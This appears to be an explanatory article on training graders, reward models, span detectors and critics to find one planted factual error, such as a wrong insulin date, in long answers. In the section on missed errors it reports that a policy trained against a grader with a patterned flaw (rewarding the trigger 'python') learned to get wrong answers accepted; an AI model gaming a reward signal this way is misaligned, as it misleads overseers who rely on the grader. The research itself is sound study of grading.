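# Training graders to find one wrong detail in a long answer without rejecting what is correct

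## The task, the kinds of grader and the two ways to fail

A grader is a model that judges another model's answers. Developers use graders to compare systems, to filter answers before users see them, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model (the policy) writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Long factual answers are hard to grade because one answer can contain dozens of true statements and a single false one. A useful grader has to find the false statement and accept the true ones. Developers can teach this by training the grader on pairs of answers that differ in a single detail, which is right in one answer and wrong in the other.

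### One wrong date among forty claims

A user asks how researchers discovered insulin, and a model replies with about 600 words containing 40 claims, where a claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own. The reply covers the work of Frederick Banting, James Collip and John Macleod in Toronto, the purification of the pancreatic extract, the 1923 Nobel Prize for Banting and Macleod, and the first injection into a patient, a 13-year-old boy named Leonard Thompson, in January 1922. If the reply dated the injection to January 1923 instead, that claim would be false and the other 39 would still be true.

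The error is one word in about 600, less than 0.2% of the text. Errors that models make unprompted take up more of the text, but often not much more. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported tokens (words or pieces of words) made up 2.77% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer on average, with a median of 1.87%, on a financial question-answering benchmark. The share depends heavily on the task. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) brings together human-annotated collections in which the share was about 4% of words when a model answered from a supplied passage and 23% when it wrote biographies.

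The form of the insulin answer doesn't help a grader tell 1922 from 1923 either, because both versions have the same length, layout and confident tone. Graders do rely on such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type among the features that can raise a score.

To catch the error, the grader must know the date, look it up, or notice a conflict inside the answer. The date 1923 looks plausible on its own, but if the answer also mentioned that the Toronto group published its results with patients in 1922, a careful reader could catch the error without knowing any history.

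In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) tested models on Japanese newspaper articles. They replaced single words or numbers, for instance moving a year by up to five years, and asked the models to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no longer its newest model, did much better on errors visible from the surrounding text than on errors that required outside knowledge. Overall, it found 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong. Its F1 score, an average of those two percentages weighted toward the lower one, was 52%. On 147 errors that the newspaper had itself corrected in print, F1 fell to 17%. A grader with a search tool might do considerably better, but the experiment did not include one.

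### Reward models, span detectors and critics

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Its training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that the first answer is the better one:

P(first answer better) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between scores matters, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A score of 3.1 for the insulin answer therefore does not show whether it contains a wrong date. If the 1922 version scores 3.1 and the 1923 version scores 2.9, the model gives the correct version a probability of σ(0.2), or about 55%, of being preferred, whereas a gap of 2 would give 88%.

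In training, that single number applies to the whole answer. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and computes an advantage for each, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Li and colleagues show that when a few wrong tokens make the advantage negative, the update makes the correct tokens less likely as well as the wrong ones. In the insulin answer, Banting's name and Thompson's age would get the same penalty as "1923".

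Such a coarse signal can still train a model. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The share of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. This is probably because correct statements appear in both good and bad answers, so their rewards and penalties roughly cancel over a group, whereas a given error appears only in bad answers. The method stops working when every answer in a group contains an error, because they all get 0 and there is nothing to compare. With forty claims per answer, that could happen often. In the financial sample of Li and colleagues, 94.7% of groups of eight answers contained at least one faulty answer, and groups in which most answers were faulty accounted for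 about three quarters of all hallucinations.

A span detector takes the question and the answer, usually with some reference text, and returns the words it classifies as wrong. For the insulin answer, it should return "1923". Developers need word-level labels to train a span detector. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a dataset of long answers with a label on every token. The detector's output can be used directly in training, as *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests for its own detector.

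In Li and colleagues' version, a language model extracts the claims, checks each against the supplied documents and narrows every false claim down to the words that make it false. Each wrong token then gets an advantage of −1, and each token in a correct claim gets N⁻/N⁺, the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of correct ones. If the only wrong token is "1923" and the correct claims cover 300 tokens, "1923" gets −1 and each of the 300 gets 1/300, so the total is zero. The balance matters because penalties alone can teach a model to write less, and a fixed bonus for every correct token can teach it to pad. The method gave more faithful answers than the competing training methods in all six combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

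Marks also give a verdict on the whole answer, since any mark means the answer is faulty. But Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium* that a whole-answer verdict does not show where the error is without a further step to find it.

A critic takes the same inputs and writes out what is wrong and where, for example "The first injection took place in January 1922, not January 1923." Because this gives both the location and the correction, the policy can revise the answer and a person can check the objection. The verifier Gandalf, described in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), is close to a critic. It checks the work of AI agents against a list of criteria and returns a verdict for each one, with its reasoning and the evidence it inspected. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues tested it on investment-banking and personal-productivity tasks.

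Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score, however, and a grader can get the score wrong even when its critique is right. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models grade students' mathematics, describes cases in which the judge identified the student's key error but still scored the work too high. Similarly, a critic could point out that the insulin date is wrong and still pass the answer.

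### Agreement with a source and truth about the world

"Wrong" can mean two things. Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness, which is support from a designated source, from factuality, which is consistency with the facts. If a user pastes in a school handout that misprints the date of the first injection as January 1923, an answer that repeats the date is faithful to the handout but false. An answer that gives the true date, January 1922, is unfaithful because it contradicts the handout. If the handout says only "the early 1920s", January 1922 is true but unsupported. A grader trained to one standard will appear to make mistakes when judged by the other, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the annotators applied.

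In practice a grader that aims at truth often works from documents too, but it retrieves them itself. It then matters how the grader treats claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. Li and colleagues count these as hallucinated, along with claims the documents contradict. Chen and colleagues set the reward to zero only for a contradiction. If none of the documents dates the first injection, the stricter rule flags both "January 1922" and "January 1923", and the looser rule flags neither. Part of a grader's error rate thus depends on this choice, which is made before training.

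### Missed errors and over-rejection

A grader can fail to flag an error, or it can flag something correct. Both failures need a unit:

| | Single claims | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | Share of wrong claims that the grader does not flag | Share of answers with an error that the grader passes |
| Over-rejection rate | Share of correct claims that the grader flags | Share of clean answers (those with no factual error) that the grader rejects |

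Counting by claim and counting by whole answer can give different results. Suppose a grader passes "January 1923", which is wrong, but flags Thompson's age, which is correct. If we count by claim, it missed the only error and wrongly rejected one of 39 correct claims, or 2.6%. If we count by whole answer, it made no mistake, because it rejected an answer that does contain an error. Only a test of localisation, meaning whether the grader points to the right place, shows that it rejected the answer for the wrong reason. On the clean version of the answer, the same false flag would cause a wrongful rejection, and small error rates per claim add up quickly over forty claims.

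A reward model that compares two answers doesn't fit this scheme as well. If it ranks the 1923 version above the 1922 version, it has made one mistake, which is neither a missed error nor a false rejection. The two rates apply only once someone sets a score below which answers fail.

Neither rate means much alone. A grader that approves every claim in the insulin answer is right 39 times out of 40, an accuracy of 97.5%, and has no use. A grader that flags everything misses nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use a quantity that catches both cases, here in terms of whole answers:

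J = 1 − missed-error rate − over-rejection rate

Both of these useless graders get J = 0. When a grader's mistakes are random, J scales the learning signal that reaches the policy, so a grader with J = 0.5 provides half the signal that a perfect grader would.

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of imperfect graders, many of them on mathematics and code, and concluded that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while errors that follow a pattern can ruin it if the policy can learn to get wrong answers accepted. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python" reduced the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader.

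Dücker and colleagues argue that over-rejection is the milder fault, since it withholds credit from good work without rewarding bad work, though they did not measure the effect on training. For long factual answers, this seems to understate the harm. A grader that habitually flags exact dates encourages the policy to write "in the early 1920s" instead, and Li and colleagues warn that penalties on whole answers may produce this kind of short, cautious text.

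A large shift from one failure to the other may not show in summary scores. Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf on the banking tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and then with GPT-6.1-Sol as the underlying model, and found no statistically clear difference in F1. Yet their counts imply that, after the change of model, Gandalf missed about 3% of unmet criteria, down from about 14%, and wrongly rejected about 16% of satisfied criteria, up from about 7%.

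The usual vocabulary makes such comparisons harder. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Dücker and colleagues and Huang and Lane treat the error as the thing to detect, so they use the term for correct material that the grader flags. "Miss" can also be confusing. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) uses it for correct answers marked wrong. In that paper, a grader that required an exact text match "missed" 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, which is a whole-answer over-rejection rate of 42% and a missed-error rate of zero. Stating the direction of the mistake each time avoids the confusion and makes the term "false positive" unnecessary.

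### Minimal pairs and hard negatives

The two insulin answers, identical except for 1922 and 1923, form a minimal pair. The case for training on such pairs is one of elimination. When two people or models write answers independently, the more accurate answer may also be longer and tidier, and a reward model can learn to prefer length and still get the training label right. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is a sum:

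r = a · length + b · formatting + c · (date is correct)

The first two terms are equal in both answers, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only c. Training can therefore widen the gap only by giving more weight to the date. The pair also provides an exact label for training a span detector, because whoever planted the error knows which word is wrong. For a critic, the known change determines what a good critique has to mention.

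Real networks have no separate term for a correct date. A model might memorise that 1922 goes with insulin, or learn to detect traces left by the editing, so how the pairs are built matters a lot. Near-identical answers also tend to give a reward model only weak updates, according to *When Distance Distracts* (2025).

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on nearly minimal pairs. In each pair, one copy of a 1,000- to 8,000-token answer has false statements inserted, one per 1,000 tokens, and the other has similar but true statements in the same places. GPT-4o became less accurate as the answers grew, even though the longer ones contained more errors to find, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. A Skywork reward model handled length better but was more accurate on errors near the end. Both models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size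 for newer graders.

A hard negative is a wrong answer that graders easily mistake for a right one. An answer with the date changed to "January 1923" could be one. Changing the date to "January 1823" also makes a minimal pair with the original, but the error is easier to catch because the century clashes with every other date in the answer. A fluent answer with one plausible invention can also be a hard negative, even if it isn't part of a pair. Difficulty also depends on the grader, since a model that knows the date of Thompson's injection will easily catch even "January 1923".

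## Making answers that differ in one detail

To make a pair like the two insulin answers, developers plant one error in a correct answer. They could instead collect errors that models make unprompted, but *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) says these are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and are expensive to annotate. Developers know how to label an error they planted, but the label is right only if the new claim is false and the rest of the answer is still true, so much of the work is checking both conditions.

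### From a verified answer to a labelled pair

Every claim in the original answer has to be correct. If each of the 40 claims had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of such answers would contain an error before editing. An unnoticed error matters less for a reward model, which compares two copies that both contain it, so its effect largely cancels. A span detector or a critic is trained on a label that marks the false claim as correct, and learns to accept it. Claims are easier to check if the answer comes with a source. *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) made its training data from answers to questions about financial documents, and kept only answers grounded in the document supplied.

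The editor, which can be a person, a program or a language model, then chooses a claim and a type of error:

| Error type | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Thompson received the first injection in January 1922 | … in January 1923 |
| Number | a 13-year-old boy | a 15-year-old boy |
| Name | Banting and Macleod won the 1923 Nobel Prize | Banting and Collip won … |
| Relation | Banting worked in Macleod's laboratory | Macleod worked in Banting's laboratory |
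| Negation | Insulin is not a cure for diabetes | Insulin is a cure for diabetes |
| Invented addition | (nothing) | Thompson's parents had twice refused the treatment |

Some of these edits are easier to label than others. Historical records establish the date and the prize, but they may not show whether Thompson's parents ever refused treatment. The editor therefore knows that the invented sentence is unsupported but can't be sure that it is false. This makes the sentence more suitable for a grader that checks faithfulness to a source than for one that checks truth.

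The edit should change as few words as possible. Each faulty example in *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that models write after calling a software tool, contains a single well-defined edit. Asking a model to write a wrong answer freely would also change the style and make it hard to identify the wrong words.

A changed claim can still be true. If the editor changes "a 13-year-old boy" to "a teenage boy", a grader trained to reject the new version would learn to reject correct claims. Some published instructions make this mistake likely. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which covers plain-language summaries of medical research, gives a language model a list of ways to make a sentence unfaithful. One is to use a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", but if a dog bit the patient, then an animal did too. Another changes "more than 59 million" infected people to "more than 64 million", which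 would also be true if the real figure was 70 million. The editor or a second model has to check the new claim against a source, because comparing the two wordings won't reveal this problem.

Checking that nothing else changed is simpler, because putting "1922" back in place of "1923" should reproduce the original answer exactly. The edit could still conflict with another sentence. If the answer also says that Thompson was born in July 1908, he would have been 14 in January 1923, but the edited answer still gives his age as 13. A grader could then catch the error by arithmetic, and it would be unclear whether to mark the birth date, the age or the edited date. Changing January 1922 to February 1922 instead avoids the conflict. The problem grows when a text contains several planted errors. *ZINA* (2025), which plants errors in image descriptions, records which errors depend on which, then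 rechecks these links because many of them pointed to text that did not exist.

Finally, the editor records where the answer was changed. In Tan and colleagues' data, a tagged copy of each answer contains the type of error, the inserted words and the words they replaced. A program can strip the tags to get the faulty answer, or reverse them to get the corrected one. The same record can supply training labels for all three kinds of grader.

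If every edited answer were wrong, a grader could learn to treat signs of editing as signs of error. Developers therefore add neutral edits, such as changing "in January 1922" to "in the first month of 1922". Crome, a method for training reward models, labels an answer and its neutrally edited version as a tie. The failed edit "a teenage boy" would make a poor neutral edit because it loses information, and a grader that treats it as equally good might encourage vague answers.

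### From word-swapping rules to language-model editors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, automated the procedure with simple rules. Their grader, FactCC, checks whether a sentence in a summary agrees with a news article. To train it, they took sentences from the articles themselves, which were therefore correct. A program then introduced errors by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". To reword sentences without changing their meaning, they translated them into another language and back. They also duplicated or deleted random words in both correct and incorrect sentences, so the grader couldn't use clumsy wording to tell them apart.

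FactCC was trained on about a million examples generated by rule, half of them wrong, with the location of each change recorded. On sentences from real machine-written summaries, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect sentences) was 74%. The same kind of model trained on existing fact-checking data scored 52%, barely above chance. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to generate by rule.

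The swaps were sometimes crude. FactCC's rules put people, places and institutions in one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". *GO FIGURE* (2020) describes replacing a name only with another of the same type, and *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) applies the same restriction.

Cao and Wang also found that swapping in names from the article cannot produce errors that introduce something the article doesn't mention. When they annotated summaries that the model BART wrote of news articles in the XSum collection, 58.7% contained material that neither the article nor Wikipedia supported. To imitate such errors, they blanked out names or relations and had a language model fill the gaps without seeing the article. They also cut summaries off before a name and had a summarisation model write the rest. In the insulin answer, a swap within the text can change the prize's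 winners to Banting and Collip, but changing them to Banting and his colleague Charles Best requires outside knowledge because the answer doesn't mention Best.

Another of their methods used the summariser's own outputs, without editing. They collected outputs where the model had given a low probability to the start of a name or number, since errors were more common there. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a correct first name that it had added from memory. The errors in summaries selected this way are ones the model really makes, but the label is a guess based on probability.

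Language models have since taken over most of the editing. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write short answers to questions and then insert an error into each, producing about 48,000 examples in four languages. Older methods are still used. *ToolHACE* mixes answers edited by a language model with answers edited by rule and unedited model answers in which other models have marked the errors. People also still insert errors by hand, as OpenAI's contractors did when they added bugs to code to train CriticGPT.

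### What makes an edit hard to catch

An edit is hard to catch if the new claim is plausible and the sentence around it still reads naturally. Replacing a football coach's name with "Bordeaux" is easy to catch because Bordeaux is a city. Charles Best would be a good false answer to who won the Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, because he worked with Banting on the discovery and many people assume he shared the prize. The two versions should also be similar in length, so that a grader can't use length to tell which one is wrong.

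Some evidence suggests that small, plausible edits make better training data, though it comes from training summarisers, not graders. In *CO2Sum*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for the words that carry a summary's facts by deleting parts of the summary and measuring how well a language model could still predict a related sentence of the article. They then replaced these words with similar words from the article and trained the summariser to prefer the original summary. On news articles, this raised a question-based score of factual consistency from 70.2 to 72.8, while replacing random words raised it only to 70.7. Making fresh edits during training brought the score to 73.2.

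The amount of change mattered at least as much. That best result came from replacing 15% of the words. The score fell to 71.4 at 30% and to 69.8 at 40%, which was slightly worse than with no such training. Even 15% is far more than one word in 600. Near-identical answers tend to give a reward model weak updates, so the advantage of smaller edits may not extend to one-word changes.

In *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put several of these conditions into one prompt. They were training a reward model for a narrow task, judging short descriptions of what had changed between two satellite images. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro both images, a map of the true changes and a correct description, and asked it to rewrite the description with exactly one factual error, by inventing a change, moving it to the wrong place or denying that there was one. The new text had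 to keep the original's structure and be 0.8 to 1.2 times as long. The prompt also banned words such as "mask" (the map of changes) and "ground truth", because an ordinary description would not contain them and the reward model could use them to spot the false version.

The result is not quite a minimal pair, because An and colleagues' prompt allows one or two changed facts and the editor rewrites the text instead of replacing a word. Their descriptions average 84 tokens, so the length rule allows a difference of about 17 tokens either way. For a 600-word insulin answer, it would allow anything from 480 to 720 words, enough to add or remove several claims. An and colleagues also ranked the altered description below all of their model's own attempts, including the worst. A text with a single planted error could easily be more accurate than a bad attempt, so some of these rankings are probably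 wrong.

Developers can also generate many edits and keep only those a grader misses. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model, did something similar with existing data. Its training set included 21,000 examples from ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead a model. It used only the pairs that had misled one. Adding more ANLI examples did not help.

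Selecting the edits that a grader misses also selects edits that failed to introduce an error, because a good grader accepts those too. Suppose 5% of planted edits are still true, and the grader catches 90% of the false ones and accepts 95% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 edits, it would pass 95 that are false and about 48 that are true. About a third of the selected "hard negatives" would then be correct text labeled as wrong, up from 5% before selection. Developers who select edits this way should therefore check the selected ones again, preferably with a different model or a person.

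### Changing the evidence instead of the answer

A grader that remembers the date of Thompson's injection can choose between 1922 and 1923 without opening any source. To train it to read the source, developers can leave the claim alone and edit the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a large dataset, VitaminC, in this way. Applied to the insulin example, their design looks like this:

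| Claim | Passage dates the injection to January 1922 | Passage dates it to January 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson received the first injection before 1923 | Supported | Refuted |
| Thompson received the first injection after 1922 | Refuted | Supported |

Each passage supports one of the two claims and refutes the other, and the claim that is right for one passage is wrong for the other. A grader therefore has to compare claim and passage, because it can do no better than chance by looking at only one of them. This holds even if it can spot traces of editing in the passage.

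Most of the passages came from real edits to Wikipedia. A classifier picked out revisions that seemed to alter a fact, and annotators examined about 305,000 of them and found that only 35% actually did. The others included changes such as "stringent" to "drastic", so revision histories are also a good source of neutral edits. For each factual revision, annotators tried to write two opposing claims, and they avoided copying exact phrases so that the verdict could not be guessed from shared words. Schuster and colleagues also added fictional revisions, because real ones mostly concern facts that change often, such as case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

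"Get Your Vitamin C!" tested whether a model changed its verdict when the evidence changed. A model trained on FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, did so in 56% of cases. Adding the paper's VitaminC dataset to the training raised this to 86%. In a larger version of the model, the addition lowered accuracy on FEVER's ordinary claims by only 0.4 percentage points.

*MiniCheck* describes a related method that removes a sentence from the evidence instead of altering it. GPT-4 first writes two sentences that support a claim only when combined. For the claim that Thompson was 13 at the first injection, one sentence could say he was born in July 1908 and the other could date the injection to January 1922. GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that omits one. The second document doesn't support the claim unless the missing information can be inferred from the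 rest, so GPT-4 checks for that before the example goes into the training set. A second procedure removes sentences from real documents, which makes the evidence more natural.

The two procedures gave 14,000 examples. Further training on these alone raised the average balanced accuracy of an existing fact-checker, AlignScore, from 70.4% to 72.7% across ten datasets of human-labelled claims. The gain is modest, but 14,000 examples is few compared with the 4.7 million used in AlignScore's original training.

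VitaminC and *MiniCheck* cannot replace edited answers. Training on altered passages teaches a grader to judge whether a claim is faithful to a source, not whether it is true. Both datasets also use short claims, so they give a grader no practice at finding one error among forty statements. Most of VitaminC's wrong claims contradict the evidence, whereas *MiniCheck*'s merely lack support. A grader trained on *MiniCheck* would therefore learn the stricter rule of rejecting unsupported claims even when nothing contradicts them.

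### Wrong labels, editing traces and missing error types

Before using language models to insert errors at scale, Tan and colleagues had six models insert errors into financial answers and checked ten examples from each by hand. Some edits were labelled with the wrong type, such as a changed year labelled as a changed name, and one replaced a figure with the same figure. Other outputs had badly nested tags, or contained changes that the tags did not record, so nobody could recover the original. A program can repair the wrong types and identical replacements, but Tan and colleagues discarded examples with the other two faults. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 each produced one such fault, and Llama 4 Maverick produced seven. Ten examples are too few for a firm ranking, and all of these models are now old.

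They then used the three models with the fewest faults as editors, so that no single model's habits would dominate. They increased the number of errors with the length of the answer, chose the error types at random and varied the worked examples in the prompt. About a third of the 36,000 resulting examples contained no error. The mix was still uneven, with 31% of the errors concerning dates and only 8% concerning relations. Because an answer could contain several errors, the pairs often differed in more than one detail. More importantly, the checks mainly cover form. Replacing "a 13-year-old boy" with "a teenage boy" would pass them all even though it is still true, since the words differ, the tags are valid and the original is recoverable. *MiniCheck* comes closer to what is needed by checking whether the fact still follows from the remaining evidence.

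Even when every edit is labelled correctly, a grader can learn to recognise the editing model's style instead of the error if only the false answers have been edited. Developers can prevent this by editing the true answers in the same way. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, describes using one language model to rewrite both true and false texts so that its style did not reveal the label. For the insulin pair, the same editor could make a neutral edit to the correct answer. When an edit adds an invented statement, the other copy needs an addition of similar length, which is why *Long-form RewardBench* inserts true statements there.

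*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a test for such traces. Its detectors look for false statements in scientific peer reviews and were trained only on errors inserted by one model, Qwen3-32B. When they were tested on errors inserted by Mistral and Llama models, F1 generally shifted by no more than 0.05, so they had evidently learned more than patterns specific to Qwen. They might still rely on something common to all three editors, which followed the same instructions. A stricter test would use invented companies or people. If a grader without access to any source can tell which of two founding dates for a fictional company is false, it must be using a trace.

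The third problem is a narrow set of errors. Schuster and colleagues found this in PAWS, a dataset in which many altered sentences were made by swapping words. A model trained on it reached an F1 of 93% on the PAWS test, but only 60% when it had to tell factual from non-factual Wikipedia revisions. Counting how much of the sentence had changed gave 64%. The model had apparently learned to recognise one kind of edit and little about what makes an edit factual.

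Mixing methods may help. When Cao and Wang combined low-confidence summaries with edited ones, most combinations produced a more factual summariser than any single method, although the best improved the main score by less than half a point. Developers can also compare planted errors with real ones before training. *ZINA* reports that its planted errors resembled real ones in average length and frequency. This match is useful but limited, because errors of the same length, such as "1923" and "1823", may not be equally likely.

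## Training a reward model that gives the whole answer one score

A reward model can learn from the insulin pair even if no one has marked the error, because training requires only a label for the better answer. But it learns only from the gap between the two answers' scores, and with the usual training method, pairs of very similar answers have little influence.

### Why similar answers produce small updates

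Most reward models learn by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the better answer (w for "winner"), r_l is the score of the worse one (l for "loser"), and σ turns the gap between them, d = r_w − r_l, into a probability, as before. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct ranking. It is 0.13 at d = 2, 0.69 at d = 0, and 0.97 at d = −0.5, where the model ranks the pair wrongly.

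Each training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to the gradient of this loss. Tong Xie and colleagues, in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out what determines the gradient's size. A typical reward model is a language model with one extra layer, the score layer. The language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, h, which is its internal representation at the last token. The score layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, v, and adds a constant:

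r = v · h + b

The constant cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so d = v · (h_w − h_l). Differentiating the loss with respect to v gives a gradient of this size:

(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_w − h_l‖

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, which is near 0 when the model is confidently right and near 1 when it is confidently wrong. The other factor, the representation distance, is how far apart the model's internal representations of the two answers are.

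This formula is exact for the score layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derived only an upper bound, proportional to the same product. The bound assumes that when two answers have similar representations, a change in the parameters also affects them similarly. Because the actual gradients could be smaller than the bound, they also measured them. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance.

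Suppose a model misranks two pairs by the same margin, d = −0.5. One consists of a refusal and a full reply, with a distance of 10. The other is the insulin pair, with a distance of 0.5:

| | Refusal and full reply | Insulin pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, 1 − σ(−0.5) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Representation distance | 10 | 0.5 |
| Score-layer gradient | 6.2 | 0.31 |

The model is equally wrong about both, but the insulin pair changes the score layer only a twentieth as much.

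A small distance between the representations of the two versions also limits the gap between their scores. At a distance of 0.5, v must have a length of at least 4 to score the 1922 version 2 points higher. If v is shorter, the language model has to learn to represent the two versions further apart. This may be harder in a long answer, since a date in the middle can affect the score only if it changes the representation at the last token.

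The same difference between representations determines how training on a pair changes the scores of other answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if only the score layer is trained, one step changes the score of any other answer in proportion to h · (h_w − h_l), where h represents that other answer. The insulin pair therefore helps with a wrong date in an answer about penicillin only if the model represents the two errors similarly. If the difference mostly encodes "1922 rather than 1923", the model may learn to prefer 1922 even in answers where it is wrong. This is a reason to train on many facts, including some for which 1923 is the right date.

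### Giving close pairs more weight

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = μ / ‖h_w − h_l‖

Here μ is a running mean of the distances seen in training. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. If μ is 5, the refusal pair gets a weight of 0.5 and the insulin pair a weight of 10, and both score-layer gradients become 3.1. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss simply by moving the two representations apart.

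The running mean is needed because the typical distance changes a lot during training. When Xie and colleagues left it out, the model did worse than with the ordinary loss. Using the running mean also means that NormBT only redistributes influence between pairs. In a dataset of only minimal pairs with similar distances, every weight would be close to 1 and the method would change almost nothing. A higher learning rate might then be enough. The weighting is more useful when developers mix minimal pairs with ordinary ones.

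Xie and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs. They tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly:

| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Gain in Reasoning | Gain across all categories |
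|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

The gain in Reasoning averages just over 5 points. It was similar, at 5.2 ± 2.1 points, in a comparison of the two losses over five random seeds with half of the Unified-Feedback data. Reasoning pairs also had the smallest distances of the four categories, and most of the newly correct rankings were of close pairs, as the theory predicts. But part of the benefit may come from restraining large updates. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps update size, raised Gemma's Reasoning score from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain.

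Some of the pairs that only the NormBT model ranked correctly are nearly minimal pairs. In one, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor are identical except that the correct one tests whether j is prime and the faulty one tests whether n is. In another, a program that assigns school grades returns "E+" where it should return "E".

A grader can find these coding errors by comparing the program with the task, but it can't find a wrong date that way if nothing else in the answer conflicts with it. The weighting amplifies differences the model already represents, but it cannot add a fact that the model hasn't learned. On the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, a harder test in which guessing would be right 25% of the time, NormBT raised Gemma's score only from 31.3% to 32.5%. Gemma's score for following precise instructions rose more, from 23.8% to 31.9%. On the code section of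 another benchmark, RM-Bench, the score stayed at about 50%, so the gain in code did not appear on every test.

The weighting can also amplify bad labels. Two answers may be close because they differ in one decisive detail or because they don't differ in any way that matters. The ordinary loss gives both kinds of pair small updates, which limits the damage from bad labels on the second kind. With NormBT, the score-layer gradient is about μ times the prediction error, however close the answers are. If an editor changes only a comma and the dataset labels the new version as worse, that pair can affect the score layer as much as a pair in which the editor introduced a false date.

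Wrong labels also gain influence as training goes on. Suppose 5% of planted edits are still true, like the earlier "a teenage boy". Once the model separates the correctly labelled pairs by d = 2, its prediction error on them is 0.12, but its error on the mislabelled pairs is still 0.5 if it scores the two true versions equally. If the distance is the same in every pair, the mislabelled pairs would then account for about 18% of the total gradient size. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and warn that noisy data or near-duplicates may need careful handling. Developers who use the method on planted errors should therefore check the closest pairs first, and could also cap the weight.

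### Teaching the model what to ignore

Better weighting makes a reward model more sensitive to small differences, including irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind that adds pairs that train the model to ignore irrelevant differences.

The training data started with about 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed five qualities that a good answer should have, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. It then rewrote either the better answer to make it worse in one quality or the worse answer to make it better in one, while trying to keep the other qualities the same. Each original and its rewrite form a new pair in which it is known which answer is better.

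To teach the model not to prefer either of two irrelevant answers, Srivastava and colleagues attached both to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. For example, the two insulin answers might appear under a question about baking bread. Both are useless there, so any preference must come from something that shouldn't count, such as length or layout. If the editor had left traces in the 1923 version, this tie would discourage the model from using them. But the date is still false under the bread question, so the model also has to learn that accuracy matters only when the answer addresses the question.

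The full loss has one sum for ordered pairs and one for ties:

L = −Σ log σ(r_w − r_l) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

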